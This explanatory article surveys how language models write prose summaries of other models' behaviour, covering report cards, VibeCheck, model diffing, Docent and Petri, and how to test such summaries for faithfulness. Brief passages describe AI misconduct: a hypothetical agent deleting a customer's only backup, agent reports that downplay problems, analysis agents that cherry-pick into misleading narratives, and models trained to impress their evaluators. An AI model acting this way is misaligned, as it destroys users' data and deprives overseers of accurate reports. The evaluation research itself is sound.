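# Model-written prose summaries of another model's behaviour as an evaluation tool

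## What a behavioural summary is, and how it differs from a score

A behavioural summary is a prose description of how a language model behaves, written by another language model. Researchers collect many outputs from the model they want to study and ask a second model to describe, for example, what the first gets right and wrong in a school subject or how its manner differs from a competitor's. Most evaluations of language models produce a number instead. Prose can include more detail than a number, but language models can write fluent, plausible prose about almost anything, so a summary can read well even when it is wrong or would be true of every model on the market.

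### The same model as prose, as a percentage and as a rank

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, is a convenient example because people have evaluated it in all of these ways. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes a summary of its performance on high-school physics questions. Each report card covers one model on one skill or topic in roughly ten entries. The entry on Newton's laws credits the model with "a solid understanding" and correct use of the equations of motion, but also lists "a misunderstanding of Newton's third law in identifying action-reaction pairs" and trouble with forces on inclined planes. According to the entry on electromagnetism, the model correctly describes how electric fields behave but makes significant errors when integrating a field to find a potential difference. A physics teacher who read these entries would know which homework not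 to use the model for.

The physics questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. *MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 56.3% for Llama 3 70B on the same subject, against 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama averaged 76.5% over the whole exam, so it did worse than usual on physics. (The paper does not specify whether this was the chat version that Yang and colleagues studied, so the match with the card is rough.) These scores help anyone choosing between the two models for physics in a way the card alone cannot, but they don't show what kind of question each model gets wrong. For Llama, Wang and colleagues took the answer from the probabilities the model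 assigned to the options, so there was no written working to inspect.

An arena ranking orders models by people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group then running the site, reported that Llama 3 70B had climbed to the top of the English leaderboard, with over 50,000 contests. Leaving out ties, its win rate against five leading rivals ranged from 47.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) to 51.3% (Claude 3 Opus), so voters put it about level with the best models of that spring. This result and the 56.3% in physics can both be right, because Arena users ask whatever they like, and LMSYS classed only about 27% of a sample of their prompts as hard.

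The ranking did not explain Llama 3's success, so the LMSYS analysts sorted the prompts by topic and difficulty and compared the tone of the answers. They concluded that Llama 3 was friendlier and more conversational than its rivals, stronger on open-ended writing and weaker on closed problems in maths and coding. Their explanation is very nearly a behavioural summary, except that people wrote it instead of a model.

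Arena rankings usually appear as Elo ratings or something close to them. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses in pairwise contests, and it comes from chess. After each contest a player's rating R changes to

R′ = R + K(S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)).

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Q is the opponent's rating, and E is the result expected from the two ratings. K sets the size of the step. Yang and colleagues, who use the same formula to test their cards, set K at 32 and start every model at 1200. When two new models are compared, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. In December 2023, LMSYS announced in *Chatbot Arena* a switch from this running calculation to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the ratings to all the votes at once and gave much more stable results. The output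 still looks the same. An entry copied by the tracking site LLM Reference, in *Chatbot Arena*, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026, with 1527.5 points and a 95% interval of about nine points either side, but includes nothing about what the voters liked.

### The people's jobs that models do

The subject model, which Yang and colleagues call the student, is the model whose behaviour the summary describes. The writer model reads the subject's outputs and drafts the summary. In most of their experiments, the writer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from 40 questions and answers per summary. A grader is a language model that tests a finished summary, for instance by guessing which of two models the summary describes, and they used Llama 3.1 405B for most of that guessing.

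An LLM judge is any language model that marks or compares pieces of text, and a grader is an LLM judge that is given a summary. LMSYS used an LLM judge when it had GPT-3.5 rate the friendliness of each arena answer from 1 to 5.

The writer's raw material may be short answers, as in the physics exam, or transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a conversation or of an agent's run. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the transcript includes its tool calls.)

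Whatever material a behavioural summary draws on, its sentences are generalisations, and they can lack the denominator that a percentage has. "Shows a misunderstanding of Newton's third law" could rest on one wrong answer in forty or on six. Human readers are no more exact. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of model outputs, found that participants spoke of "diversity" and "similarity" without any shared measure of either. One called it an "impression test". Some wanted a handful of outputs before they would judge, and others wanted hundreds. Another participant had noticed that a model asked for stories about a boy and his pet might vary the plot a good deal but always name the boy Joe and the dog Fido, and wondered whether that counted as similar. Text has no agreed unit of variation that would settle this. A writer model given the same stories could truthfully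 call them varied or repetitive, and its choice would shape what a reader believes about the model that produced them.

### Documents that resemble a behavioural summary

A "report card" is easy to confuse with a model card, which a developer writes about its own product. Meta's card for Llama 3 gives the intended uses (commercial and research, in English), the amount of training text (over 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments), an estimate of the carbon emitted in training and a table of benchmark results. Much of this is information that no outsider could work out from the model's answers. But the card doesn't describe how the model handles a particular topic, such as inclined planes. It also lists a score of 82.0 for Llama 3 70B on MMLU, more than five points above the average that Wang and colleagues obtained, so percentages too depend on who runs the test and which version they use.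 A system card is a related document in which a developer reports on a model's risks and safety testing. It often contains qualitative description, and it differs from a behavioural summary mainly in who did the reading and writing.

LLM judges also produce prose, since researchers often ask them to explain their scores. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that show two models' answers side by side with a model-written rationale for preferring one. Each rationale concerns a single pair of answers, so "Answer B skips a step in the algebra" may be accurate without showing whether model B usually skips steps. A thousand rationales are good material for a summary, but a person or a model still has to find the pattern in them.

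A model's description of itself is a different kind of evidence from a behavioural summary. If a user asks Llama 3 70B whether it is good at physics, the reply comes from its training and whatever instructions it has received, not from a record of graded answers. The reply might be right, but it isn't based on a particular set of outputs, so a reader can't check it the way they can check a behavioural summary against the forty answers it describes.

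A behavioural summary can come close to a self-description when the same model is both writer and subject. Yang and colleagues published an excerpt from a card on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also their usual writer. (Their appendix lists the subject under that name but gives the identifier of the older Claude 3 Sonnet, so the writer and subject may have been different models.) The card is still a behavioural summary because the writer worked from a record, though the writer may have been biased.

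A summary of a single transcript is the closest thing to a behavioural summary, but it describes what happened in one session rather than how a model tends to behave. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese between AI systems, contains 72 such summaries. Four evaluator systems each summarised 18 transcripts, suggesting two improvements per transcript and giving numerical scores. The researchers reached a general finding about the counsellors' behaviour only by counting across the whole set. The most common complaint was that the counsellor went on to questions, advice or planning before reflecting back what the client had implied about feelings or values.

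### From hand-written reports to model-written ones

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people wrote the accounts of its behaviour that went beyond scores. OpenAI wrote a system card, and Bubeck and colleagues wrote a long paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Yang and colleagues cite both as inspiration for their cards, but note that such reports require a great deal of human inspection and that each team works differently, so there is no standard method to repeat on the next model.

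The machinery for automating this work already existed, in a line of research that had nothing particular to do with evaluating chatbots. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, wanted a computer to explain in words how one large collection of texts differs from another. They gave GPT-3 a few samples from each collection, usually five, because its input limit allowed little more, and had it propose descriptions such as "is military-related". A second model, the verifier, then checked each proposal on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. The aim was to find the description h with the highest classification accuracy,

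CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)],

where x₁ and x₀ are random texts from the two collections, h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if the description fits x₁ better than x₀ and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over many such pairs. A description that separates the collections perfectly gets 1. One that is equally true of both gets about one half.

On 54 tasks for which people had already written the right description, a mid-sized GPT-3 without special training or a verifier came close to the human wording only 7% of the time. The reported counts imply that adding the verifier alone raised this to about 31%. Further training of the proposing model raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The first gain came from checking the descriptions against more text than the proposing model had seen, since the same model had already been producing usable descriptions mixed in with bad ones. The method also found things people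 had overlooked. For example, several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, but it actually contrasted film reviews with plot summaries.

If the two collections are the outputs of two language models, the same procedure yields difference claims, such as "model A does X more than model B". Before it was used this way, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) made the general case for qualitative evaluation by machine in *QualEval*. They argued that a single number hides the detail of how a model behaves and doesn't show its developers what to fix. QualEval was meant for those developers. A year later, Yang and colleagues wrote for people who want to understand a model, and proposed ways to measure whether the description can be trusted.

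VibeCheck, published by Dunlap and colleagues in October 2024, automates much of what the LMSYS post on Llama 3 did by hand. Lisa Dunlap was the first author of both. A model reads paired answers from two models and proposes "vibes", which are axes along which texts can noticeably differ, such as formal to friendly. LLM judges then place the answers on each axis. VibeCheck defines a useful vibe as one that different judges agree on, that separates the two models, and that helps predict which answer people prefer. It therefore produces a list of scored differences between two models, whereas a report card describes a single model.

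Part of the demand for such systems came from benchmarks, on which models had reached what *Evalet* (2025) calls "exceptionally high but similar performance". Users had begun comparing models by how they behave, in informal trials called vibe checks. Around the same time, the transcripts to be summarised grew longer. From 2025, developers of evaluation tools used writer models to summarise agent transcripts, where one run can fill hundreds of pages and the important event may be a single command in the middle.

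### What to ask of a summary

Before relying on the line about action-reaction pairs, a reader would want to know whether the forty answers contain that mistake, and whether the card as a whole gives a fair impression of them. They should also ask how specific the line is to Llama 3 70B, because a true line can still be worthless if it fits GPT-4o, or a model a tenth of the size, equally well. And since they will presumably use the model on new problems, they would want to know whether it will get a forty-first question wrong in the way the card suggests.

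It also matters who wrote the summary, because a writer model may favour its own style or the products of the company that made it. The developer of the model being summarised may have helped choose the outputs, or trained the model to impress whatever reads them. In either case, the summary could be rigged even if every sentence in it is true. To be useful, a summary should help an auditor find more problems, or find them sooner, than an auditor without one.

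A summary can do well on some of these counts and badly on others. Yang and colleagues give the example of a card on mathematics that records a model's verbal habits. A grader might match the card to the right model every time, but a reader would learn nothing about whether the model can do mathematics.

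## How one model writes a summary of another

A writer model condenses dozens or thousands of outputs into a page or two of prose, so any summary procedure discards most of their content. The simplest procedures rely on the writer model's overall impression. Others break the reading into small steps with checks in between, and each step loses different information.

### Report cards: drafting and merging

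The most obvious method is to put all the questions and answers into a single prompt and ask for a summary. Yang and colleagues call this one-pass prompting, and found that the resulting cards tended to be too general and to miss subtler habits of the subject model. With their alternative, PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization), the writer sees only a few answers at a time. PRESS starts from 40 questions with the subject's answers and a list of sub-topics, and runs through these steps five times:

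1. Draw a batch of eight questions and answers.
2. Have the writer assess the subject on each sub-topic, using only this batch. The writer also receives the correct answers, if there are any, and may propose one to three new sub-topics.
3. Add up the length of this new draft and the card so far.
4. If the total is within the limit, join the two texts end to end. If it isn't, have the writer merge them into one.

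Yang and colleagues set the limits at 768 words and 12 sub-topics.

Information is first lost in step 2, where the prompt includes the instruction "Avoid referencing specific problems". This makes a card easier to read, but readers can't trace a sentence back to the answers it is based on. The writer must also prefer "judgmental phrasing" to ambiguous wording. This discourages hedging even when there is little evidence, as when a batch of eight physics questions includes only one on inclined planes.

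More information is lost in the merging step, because the writer sees only two draft summaries and not the subject's answers. Suppose one draft says the subject understands energy conservation well and the other reports repeated errors. The writer can't count the errors, so it has to find a wording that covers both drafts, such as "generally sound, with some errors". The writer is instructed to include all relevant details, but it can keep only those that appear in the drafts.

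Yang and colleagues compared PRESS with one-pass prompting on high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry and on machine learning. For most topics PRESS did better on faithfulness and on contrastive accuracy, which is how often a grader correctly matches two cards to two sets of answers (guessing gives 50%). The fifth draft also beat the first on every topic, with contrastive accuracy rising from 64% to 69% in physics, from 61% to 65% in chemistry, and by only one or two points in the other two subjects. These gains don't isolate the effect of redrafting, since the first draft used eight answers and the fifth as many as forty. The comparison with one-pass prompting is fairer because the one-pass writer had all the answers from the start.

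### VibeCheck: proposing and scoring

PRESS does not check its finished sentences against the answers. VibeCheck, which compares two models, adds a scoring stage to do this. In each round, Dunlap and colleagues take 20 prompts, each with an answer from model A and one from model B, and split them into batches of five. GPT-4o reads each batch, typically proposes five to ten axes, and notes what "low" and "high" mean on each. A further step condenses the lists to the most common axes, so a difference that appears in only one batch will probably be dropped before scoring.

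Two other models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, then judge the answer pairs on each remaining axis. A pair scores 1 if A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if B's is higher, and 0 if they are equal or the axis doesn't apply. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so each judge gets every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so if one judge gives a 0, the pair gets the other judge's score.

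An axis has to pass two tests. The first is whether the judges agree with each other, which Dunlap and colleagues measure with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. VibeCheck drops any axis with a kappa below 0.2. Judges who agree on 60% of pairs when chance would produce 50% have a kappa of exactly 0.2, so the test removes only the vaguest axes.

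The other test uses a separation score, which is the average score on the axis ν over all the pairs in the dataset D:

sep(ν) = (1/|D|) Σ ν(p, o_A, o_B),

where p is a prompt and o_A and o_B are the two answers. VibeCheck drops axes that score below 0.05 (presumably ignoring the sign, since a negative score just means that B ranks higher). This bar is low too. If A is friendlier in 40 pairs out of 100, B is friendlier in 34 and the rest are ties, the score is 0.06 and the axis survives. "Model A is friendlier" would then be true, but few users would notice. Dunlap and colleagues don't filter for a bearing on people's preferences, which they assume because the prompt to GPT-4o asks for useful differences.

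Next, VibeCheck fits a simple statistical classifier that uses the scores to guess which model wrote which answer. A language model then looks for new axes on which the pairs that the classifier gets wrong differ. VibeCheck runs three rounds by default, and after three to five the new axes no longer improve the guesses much.

Scoring only filters proposals, so it can't recover a difference that the proposing model missed. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on answers that people and GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions. In earlier research, 200 annotators had read the same material and listed ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, though three of its ten axes (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) match a single difference on the human list. It missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts and that it sticks closely to the question, whereas people stray from it. Dunlap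 and colleagues suspect that the proposing model caused both omissions, because they relate to weaknesses of GPT models themselves.

### Clustering notes on each pair of answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built on VibeCheck but changed how recurring differences come to light. ("Model diffing" means finding systematic differences in behaviour between two models.) In their version a model takes notes on every pair of answers separately, and a clustering algorithm finds the notes that resemble each other. There are four steps:

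1. **Extract.** For each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers and attributes each one to model A or model B.
2. **Embed and cluster.** The program replaces the names of the models with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" will land together. An embedding model turns each note into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for notes of similar meaning, and the algorithm groups the notes that lie close to each other.
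3. **Summarise.** Gemini reads the notes in each cluster and writes one short, testable description of what they share.
4. **Assign a direction.** The program looks up which model each note was originally about, and the majority decides. If the leading model accounts for less than 65% of the notes, the program discards the cluster.

An invented example shows how a difference claim comes out of this. Two models answer six prompts, and the extraction step produces eleven notes.

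| Prompt | Notes from the extraction step |
|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | A asks how firm the yolk should be. B's answer is longer. |
| Why does my Python script crash? | A asks which version is installed. A's answer is longer. |
| Write a birthday message | A asks who it is for. B's answer is longer. |
| Plan a weekend in Lisbon | B asks about the budget. A's answer is longer. |
| Explain inflation | A asks whether an example would help. B's answer is longer. |
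| There's mould on my soft cheese | B recommends scraping it off and eating the rest. |

With the names masked, the five notes about questions form one cluster and the five about length form another. Four of the five questions came from A (80%), so the first cluster is kept and becomes the claim "Model A asks the user questions more than model B". B gave the longer answer only three times out of five (60%), so the cluster on length is dropped.

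The note about the cheese is unlike any of the others, and HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Kempf and colleagues used, leaves isolated points out of every cluster. B's one piece of dangerous advice therefore never reaches the summary. With a thousand prompts, there might be enough bad advice to form its own cluster, but a single serious lapse would still be left out. The claim that remains has also lost some detail. A probably needed to know the Python version in order to help, whereas the question about the yolk was closer to small talk.

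A judge model then checks each claim against the pairs of answers that produced it, without knowing which model the claim favours, and the program removes claims that the judge's verdicts contradict. (Kempf and colleagues also measured how well the survivors held up on new prompts.)

### Starting from a fixed list of concepts

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid depending on what a note-taking model happens to notice. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to break down the internal activity of a language model into recognisable concepts. When a language model processes a token, its activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts this into an even longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

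a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and offsets b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x but penalises the network for using many entries of a at once. As a result, each entry, or feature, tends to become active for one kind of content, such as mentions of dogs.

The method used by Jiang and colleagues needs no access to the subject models' internals. They fed the subjects' answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features to record each feature's highest activation in each answer. They then counted how many of each model's answers contained each feature and selected the features with the largest gap between models. A language model rewrote the labels of the top 200 features from examples and condensed them into at most ten claims.

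Recording only the highest activation means that one passing mention of a dog counts as much as a page about dogs. The list of concepts was also incomplete, with descriptions for only 61,521 of the features. This may be because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content, which a safety auditor would most want. The reader also saw answers without prompts, so "Yes, you should do it" looked the same whether the user had asked about helping a friend or hurting one. When Kempf and colleagues adapted the method, they included the prompt but still counted only features active in the answer.

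They then ran both methods on the same pairs of models, and the resulting claims often described the same behaviour at very different levels of abstraction. For a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the clustering pipeline's claim was that the model "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's was that it uses more table syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters. Three language models rated the abstraction of each claim from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.0 for the pipeline's claim and 1.33 for the autoencoder's. A direct count confirmed both claims. The share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview.

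The two methods gave less tidy descriptions of a version of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on risky financial advice. Clustering produced the plain statement that the model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". One claim from the autoencoder was that the model uses more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The connecting words are probably incidental, but a reader could easily take them for the main finding. Only the clustering pipeline reported that this model's answers were far shorter than the original's, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Length is hard to see in a list of highest activations, although the autoencoder detected shorter answers with another pair of models, through a feature linked to the end of a text.

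The low-level claims are easy to check, since anyone can test a claim about pipe characters with a simple search. Jiang and colleagues calculated that their language-model baselines cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder, partly because the baselines have to reread the answers for every new comparison. They also found that the autoencoder identified larger differences, but this advantage mostly disappeared against the improved clustering pipeline of Kempf and colleagues.

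### Summarising long agent transcripts

All these methods assume that a model can read several answers at once. But the transcript of a single agent run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the research lab Transluce noted when it presented Docent, its system for analysing such transcripts. The field still lacks a standard method for analysing them, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide with contributors from the British and American government AI institutes.

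A Docent user asks a coding agent a question in plain language, and the agent writes a short program, called an analysis plan, with two kinds of step. Query steps select, count and group transcripts with a database language, so they give the same result every time. In a reading step, a language model receives the selected material and a prompt, and returns a summary or a classification. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says the plan is visible to the user because a coding agent left to itself may "cherry-pick examples and present a misleading narrative", and the final report won't reveal it. The user can inspect every step and require approval before reading steps run.

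Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a page of Docent's documentation, includes a complete plan for finding an agent's common mistakes. A query selects 100 transcripts. GPT-5.4 mini reads them one at a time and writes "a 1-2 sentence summary of any mistakes the agent made" for each. Another query gathers the summaries, and the larger GPT-5.5 sorts them into five to ten categories. Nearly all the information loss happens in the first reading, where perhaps hundreds of pages are reduced to a sentence or two. GPT-5.5 receives only the summaries, so it cannot catch a mistake that GPT-5.4 mini missed, such as a deleted file. Because the prompt covers only mistakes, the categories will also leave out anything the agent does well.

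The settings of a reading step also limit what the model can notice. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, the model by default sees every message but no metadata, such as the task's difficulty or the final score. A user might pass in only the last five messages to save money, but then the model can't see a mistake near the start.

Docent can make the model cite the passages behind each statement, which a report card doesn't do. But Transluce warns that a step can cite only its direct inputs. In the plan above, the final categories can cite GPT-5.4 mini's summaries but not the messages, so a reader has to work back through the plan to reach the evidence. The user can measure how common a behaviour is by turning a finding into a detailed rubric and having a judge model apply it to the whole collection. This shows what share of the collection has the behaviour, which prose summaries tend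 to leave out.

Docent was in public alpha by June 2026. One of its main uses is comparing two versions of an agent. The query step finds tasks on which the newer version does worse, and a reading step compares its failed runs with the older version's successful ones. Transluce applied this to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. According to the lab's summary, reproduced in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the main cause was time-outs. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The instructions did not mention a time limit.

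Docent works on existing transcripts, whereas Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, generates its own. A person writes a short scenario, and an investigator agent called the auditor acts it out with the subject model. In one standard scenario, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode to test whether the subject will go along with destructive plans. In the example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor writes an ordinary system message and then, as the user, says it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings tonight and drive to Nevada. The subject replies, the auditor writes the next message, and so on. If the scenario needs tools, the auditor invents them and makes up their results.

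The auditor can also roll the conversation back. If the subject urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. Only the auditor keeps the abandoned branch in memory. At the end, a judge model reads the whole transcript, with the branches marked, scores each of a list of behaviours from 1 to 10, and writes a justification that cites numbered messages. In the documentation's sample judgement, the subject gets 6 for unprompted sycophancy because it offered encouragement and practical help once the auditor had softened the request. The judge also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario looked, and Meridian Labs advises checking those scores first.

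Rollback makes Petri's record a search for bad behaviour rather than a fair sample of how the subject usually acts. "Helped plan the trip" shows that some wording can get this response from the subject, but not how often real users would meet it. Each justification covers a single scenario, so to describe the subject as a whole, someone still has to summarise the justifications, or average the scores as Anthropic did in its first trial on 14 models. Anthropic conceded at the time that turning behaviour into metrics is "inherently reductive" and recommended reading the transcripts as well.

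Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for the subject to recognise. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 scenarios and 38 behaviours to score, and its conversations run for up to 30 turns by default. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

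### Choices that shape the result

Whichever procedure they use, researchers first have to choose the prompts that the subject answers. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had been given extra training to make it assume the user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither clustering nor the autoencoder found it in the answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts. To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate the prompts, and it judged only 57 likely to bring the assumption out. Even on those, the trained model showed it in fewer than 7% of answers, about the same as the original. Both methods did report real differences, such as shorter answers, but these were side effects of the training, so a reader would have received an accurate account that omitted the training's intended effect.

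Sample size matters most for rare behaviour. The Qwen model's harmful advice showed up in 3.4% of the answer pairs that Kempf and colleagues held back for testing. At that rate, a writer given 40 randomly chosen pairs, the number of answers behind a report card, would have about a one in four chance of seeing no harmful advice. If it did see some, it would usually see only one or two cases and have to decide whether to call them a tendency.

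A length limit forces similar decisions. Twelve sub-topics in 768 words leave 64 words for each, enough for a strength and a weakness or two. The writer doesn't always keep to the limit, and in one of the tests by Yang and colleagues the cards averaged 899 words. A cap on the number of claims has much the same effect. Jiang and colleagues stopped at ten and Kempf and colleagues generated 40 with the same method, so a difference ranked eleventh would appear only in the longer list.

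The layout of a summary also makes a difference. Yang and colleagues tried their cards as a list of headed entries, as a nested list with separate fields for strengths and weaknesses, and as a single paragraph. With the simple list, a grader correctly matched cards to models 69% of the time on average across four subjects, compared with 67% for the nested list and about 63% for the paragraph. The grader was Llama 3 70B, so people might rank the three formats differently.

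## Faithfulness: whether the summary is true to the record

A behavioural summary can misrepresent the record in three ways. It may contain a claim that nothing in the outputs supports. It may get the proportions wrong, for example by using "often" for something that happened twice in forty answers. Or it may omit something the reader needed to know. Each failure needs its own check, and most published tests cover only one.

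Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose a writer model reads the transcripts of 200 jobs done by a coding agent. It reports that the agent finishes most jobs without help, usually asks before changing files outside the project, and tries another approach when a test fails. The claims and proportions are right, since the agent finished 186 jobs and asked permission nine times out of ten. But in job 131 the agent deleted a customer's only backup, and the summary doesn't mention this. A customer who relied on the summary might give the agent access to files it should never touch.

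A checker that treats faithfulness as a single quality could easily pass this summary. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that checks an agent's message to its user against the full work record. The model lists factual errors, omissions, and "downplayed problems" that the message hides or softens, each separately. These messages are the agent's own accounts of its work, but the same categories would suit a behavioural summary. For example, a summary that said the agent "occasionally changes files without asking" would downplay what happened in job 131.

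### Card Elo

Yang and colleagues call a card faithful if the behaviours it describes, "taken as a whole", accurately capture the model's overall ability at the skill. They test this by rating the same models twice, once from their answers and once from their cards, and checking whether the ratings agree.

The ratings based on answers, called ground-truth Elo, come from comparing two models on one MMLU question at a time. If one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, the first wins. If both are right or both are wrong, the contest doesn't count. With 17 models paired in both orders and 60 questions per topic, each topic has 16,320 comparisons. The Elo formula turns the wins and losses into ratings.

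For Card Elo, a grader (GPT-4o mini) reads two report cards and picks the better model without seeing any answers. It judges each pair twice, with the cards in reversed order the second time, so a pair of models needs two comparisons instead of 120. Yang and colleagues then calculate R², the coefficient of determination, between the two sets of ratings. In its usual form this is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

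where yᵢ is model i's rating from its answers, ŷᵢ is the rating that a straight line predicts from its card rating, and ȳ is the average of the yᵢ. R² is 1 if the card ratings predict the answer ratings perfectly, and 0 if they are no help.

Card Elo had a higher R² than both the models' Chatbot Arena ratings and few-shot Elo, in which the grader compares a few sample answers from each model (usually four) instead of cards. This was true on the MMLU topics and on a private set of Chinese grammar exercises. Yang and colleagues repeated few-shot Elo with ten different sets of samples. Even the average of those ten ratings was less faithful than Card Elo, though it took ten times as many comparisons.

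So the cards contain information about skill at a particular topic, which a general popularity rating lacks. But neither alternative is a very strong comparison. Four sample answers give little to judge from, and the writer of an MMLU card had seen forty, along with the correct solutions. The percentage of those forty answers that were right would have been a tougher comparison. The models also ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, and such a varied group is easier to rank than models of similar ability. On the grammar exercises, GPT-4o mini judged both the answers and the cards, so some of the agreement may reflect that grader's consistent tendencies.

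The main objection is that agreement on rank doesn't show that the individual sentences are true. If the writer of the physics card for Llama 3 70B had swapped its verdicts on Newton's laws and electric fields, the card would give a physics teacher exactly the wrong advice, but the overall grade would be about the same and the grader would probably vote the same way. Card Elo also wouldn't detect a writer that overrated every model equally, because the order would stay the same. Job 131 would barely affect the score, because it is one failure among 200 results.

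A low R² would still have been evidence against the cards' accuracy, since a summary that gets the overall grade wrong is unlikely to be right about the details. But a high R² doesn't show that the details are right, so they need a separate test.

### Checking claims one at a time

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a writer model reads individual outputs. The system takes outputs that have already failed an automatic test, names the most important problem in each, then groups the problems into types and counts how many fall into each type. To check the diagnoses of individual outputs, the researchers diagnosed 297 failures by hand, from 12 datasets that included translation, school mathematics and pizza orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether the system's diagnosis of each failure matched the human one.

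The best models were right about two-thirds of the time. The paper's text gives a range of 62 to 67%, while its results table lists 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.3% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Accuracy varied widely by task. GPT-4o matched the human diagnosis in 94% of the pizza orders, where the correct output has a strict format, but in only 19% of questions from lifestyle forums. The grader was also fallible, since strong commercial models agreed with a human only 85 to 90% of the time on a sample of 50 verdicts.

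Chirkova and colleagues found three recurring reasons for a mismatch:

- **Faulty logic.** In one test, an answer passed if it contained the reference text anywhere. The reference was a name in Russian and the model had written it in English, so the answer failed. GPT-4o blamed some extra information about Instagram, but extra text can't prevent a match.
- **Oversimplification.** One biomedical question was ambiguous, and the model's answer and the reference answer were both reasonable. GPT-4o merely reported that the answer lacked the term "Leishmania species".
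- **Two valid descriptions.** A human annotator noted that an answer had stopped at the length limit, while GPT-4o called it an incomplete overview. Both were right, but the grader counted this as an error.

The last of these makes the two-thirds figure somewhat too harsh, and the writers available in late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o. The other two matter more for a summary than random slips would. If a writer misreads thirty outputs in thirty different ways, the mistakes will probably disappear when it looks for common patterns, but if it attributes every failed match to extra text, the report will have a large category for a problem that doesn't exist.

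Some kinds of false claim are much less common. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes that agents write for themselves when they run out of context. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4% of readable notes and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3%. These rates cover only false statements about what the agent may do. They could be too low, because the readers checked only notes that an automatic rule had flagged.

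People have also rated finished descriptions. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions with verifiable answers, searches for ones that a subject model gets wrong, and clusters the failures. A language model then describes each of the larger clusters from a few typical failures and a few at the cluster's edge. Each edge case is paired with the most similar question that the subject model got right, to show where the weakness stops. Without these contrasts, the describing model might report difficulty with one kind of physics problem as difficulty with physics in general.

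Five annotators, all computer science students, gave the descriptions an encouraging average of 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness. However, they saw only several representative failures from each cluster, so they couldn't tell whether a description fitted the rest. They also didn't see the similar questions that the subject had answered correctly, which are needed to reveal an overgeneralisation.

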